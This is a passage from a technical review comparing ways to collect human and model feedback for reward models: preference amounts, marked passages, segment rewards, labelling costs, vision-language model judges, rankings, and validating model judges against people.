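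In a second experiment, a reward model supplied exact amounts. Training on them for 2,000 steps gave better results than training with DPO for 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if that meant getting only a tenth as many labels. The results support a figure closer to a seventh, and only for amounts without errors.

The third experiment used the human amounts to train a chatbot:

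| Measure | DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The argument predicts this pattern of gains on important answers and losses on style. The theoretical point is sound, but the practical gain is still uncertain because the evidence is thin. The style figures match six and five correct answers out of nine, so that group may have been tiny. The results also changed a lot with a setting that controls how far training can move the model. At one value the first row became 50% against 65%, and at another both methods got 34%.

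### Marking passages and steps

People who are already comparing two long answers can also mark the good and bad passages in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds on average to compare two answers about a source document. Comparing them and also marking passages, with reasons, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

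People disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average. The language model that wrote the answer then rewrote these passages one at a time, and the training algorithm treated each version as better than the one before. Two answers therefore yield about ten training pairs instead of one. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs and acknowledge that an intermediate version may be worse than the original if it becomes inconsistent.

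Four people compared the resulting chatbots. The one trained on ordinary comparisons reached an Elo score of 1465, and the one trained on every rewriting step reached 1634. With a 169-point gap, the higher-rated chatbot would win about 73% of the time, but the uncertainty is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Training on only the original and the final rewrite gave 1612, so most of the gain came from having a much better answer to learn from rather than from having more pairs. The experiment covers one small model with 8 billion parameters, and part of the gain may come from the model's skill at rewriting.

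People hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. They didn't necessarily disagree, since nobody had to mark everything, but with so little exact overlap, the absence of a mark is weak evidence of a passage's quality.

Short segments of two answers are awkward to compare because a sentence in one usually has no counterpart in the other. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human preferences between segments are hard to collect and suggests rating each segment instead.

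A step in a mathematical solution has a clearer standard, because it either follows from the earlier steps or doesn't. But judging the tenth step requires understanding the first nine. Marking ten steps of one solution should therefore take little longer than checking the whole solution, while marking one step in each of ten solutions requires ten readings. The record of a long task may be too long for anyone to read in full. Judging short extracts then saves a lot of time but, as with short clips, risks missing the one serious mistake.

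An algorithm can also divide the credit for an answer without extra labels. Yin and colleagues cut each answer into segments wherever a language model finds the next token hard to predict, which tends to happen at the start of a new phrase. Their reward model gives each of the $T$ segments a reward, and the answer's value is the average:

$$\hat R(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t$$

The usual Bradley–Terry loss then fits these values to people's comparisons of whole answers. Averaging the values matters because summing them can reward padding. For example, two segments worth 0.8 and 0.6 have a sum of 1.4 and an average of 0.7. Adding a segment worth 0.1 raises the sum to 1.5 but lowers the average to 0.5. The method performed well compared with both whole-answer and single-token rewards on three chatbot benchmarks. Unlike SP3O, which used a separate judgement for each pair of sentences,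 this method has no direct evidence about which segment people liked, so it can still credit the wrong one.

### What text labels cost

The price of a text label depends mainly on how much a person has to read. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked whether short answers matched the correct ones. They gave 10,800 labels in about six hours each and received $75 each. The other two rows combine the times from CH-Wang and colleagues with the $15 an hour that Whitfill and Slocum paid:

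| Task | Time per label | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|
| Check a short answer against the correct one | 6 s | 2 cents |
| Compare two long answers | 419 s | $1.75 |
| Compare them and mark passages | 455 s | $1.90 |

Five hours of work yields about 43 comparisons of long answers, or 3,600 comparisons of robot clips at 5 seconds each. An extra question that takes half a minute would make each robot label take seven times as long, but would add only 7% to the time needed to compare two long answers. Asking for scores, amounts or marked passages along with the comparison therefore makes much more sense for text.

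### Vision-language models as teachers

A model can also answer the questions in place of a person. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) used a vision-language model to teach simulated robots. The model received a written goal and two still images from the robot's attempts, described how well each achieved the goal, and chose the better one. Still images were enough because success depended on where objects ended up, such as whether a drawer was open.

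In all seven tasks, robots learned better from these comparisons than from scores between 0 and 1 that a vision-language model gave to single images. In the drawer-opening task, most scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. The comparisons matched or beat perfect labels on six of the seven tasks, although the vision-language model made more mistakes when the two images were alike.

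Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, got the opposite result with a newer model and a few named rating classes, such as bad, average and good. With the same number of questions, ratings beat the method from *RL-VLM-F* on all but one or two of seven groups of robot-arm and household tasks. On the household tasks, which were limited to 75 questions each, the agents taught by comparisons learned almost nothing. Two or three rating classes worked better than four.

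The researchers had also improved White and colleagues' rating method. They made sure every training batch contained all the classes, and they replaced the cross-entropy loss with the absolute error, which for one rating comes to

$$L=2\,(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of the class the model chose. If $P$ is 0.01, perhaps because the rating is a mistake, this loss is 1.98, while cross-entropy would be 4.6 and has no upper limit. Mistaken ratings therefore do less damage. The change in the loss helped more than the balanced batches did. The comparisons had no such protection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from asking for ratings.

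Models can also rank several images in one question. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, fitted such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item, the same calculation that ResponseRank applies to response times. The vision-language model answered about four groups of images in each of 182 rounds of training. Average success rates over five runs were:

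| Labels per round | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, with a description first | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Four pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Four rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Four rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Four rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No ranking length was best throughout, and the uncertainty was as large as most of the differences. Splitting the rankings into pairs and using the Bradley–Terry loss worked about as well as keeping them whole. No difference the researchers tested was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Rankings of five also required the model to process 20 images per round instead of 8.

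Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three images per round on the drawer task. This took 182 calls to the model, compared with 728 for pairs and 1,456 for pairs with a description. The average success rate was 49%, with individual runs ranging from 0% to 85%. Rankings are a reasonable way to reduce calls, but so far they haven't produced clearly better agents.

### Which reasons for comparing survive

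Using a language model as the judge removes two reasons for preferring comparisons to scores. The first is that comparisons save human time. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues paid 0.6 cents per score and 1.3 cents per comparison for labels from GPT-3.5. The comparisons cost about twice as much because the model judged each pair in both orders. The second reason is that a person's scoring standards can drift. A model that judges each item in a fresh session has no record of earlier items, so its standards can't rise as the agent improves unless someone changes the model or the instructions.

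Coarse scores remain a problem. Landesberg had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, 60% were tied when scored and 4% were tied when compared directly. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and choosing by comparison achieved 61%. When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but one was better, it picked the better one in a direct comparison 78.5% of the time. Squared error also remains sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because that sensitivity comes from the learning algorithm.

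Comparisons may lose their advantage when there are more answers to judge. When Landesberg had models compare every pair among four answers and adjusted for the amount of text they processed, comparisons did worse than scores.

Model judges also make mistakes specific to comparing answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding irrelevant but attractive features to answers reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of scores. The two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) picked winners even between answers whose scores were almost equal, and often picked a different winner when asked again. Models may also favour an answer because of its position. *J1* (2025) describes a judge trained to score answers one at a time, which can't have this bias because it never sees two answers together.

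When a model is the judge, a sensible procedure is to have it compare each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if its preference changes. Scoring is a cheaper alternative if, on a sample of pairs, the scores are rarely tied and agree with people as often as the comparisons do.

### Human labels for checking the judge

People still have to check that the model judges as they would. They should do this with pairs of answers that are as close in quality as those the model will compare in use. In Landesberg's data, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 for answers of similar quality. Including deliberately bad answers raised it to 0.82, although the model was no better at choosing among answers of similar quality. The reference scores came with the dataset, so these correlations measure agreement with older labels rather than with new human judgements.

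Some pairs need to be judged by several people, or twice by the same person, to show how much agreement is possible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. A language model judge that matches individual human choices 68% of the time on such pairs may be doing as well as anyone can.

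Low agreement can also mean that people want different things. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 scores and comparisons of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. One label per item would not have been enough to tell this kind of disagreement from careless labelling.

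A check on 400 pairs measures an agreement rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. For robot clips at 5 seconds a pair, this takes just over half an hour. For long answers at 419 seconds a pair, it takes 47 hours and costs about $700, or $2,100 with three people per pair. People also have to repeat the check on new behaviour as the agent improves. *Preference VLM* (2025) uses human answers in the training itself. A vision-language model compares the robot's clips, and people add answers up to a fixed limit.
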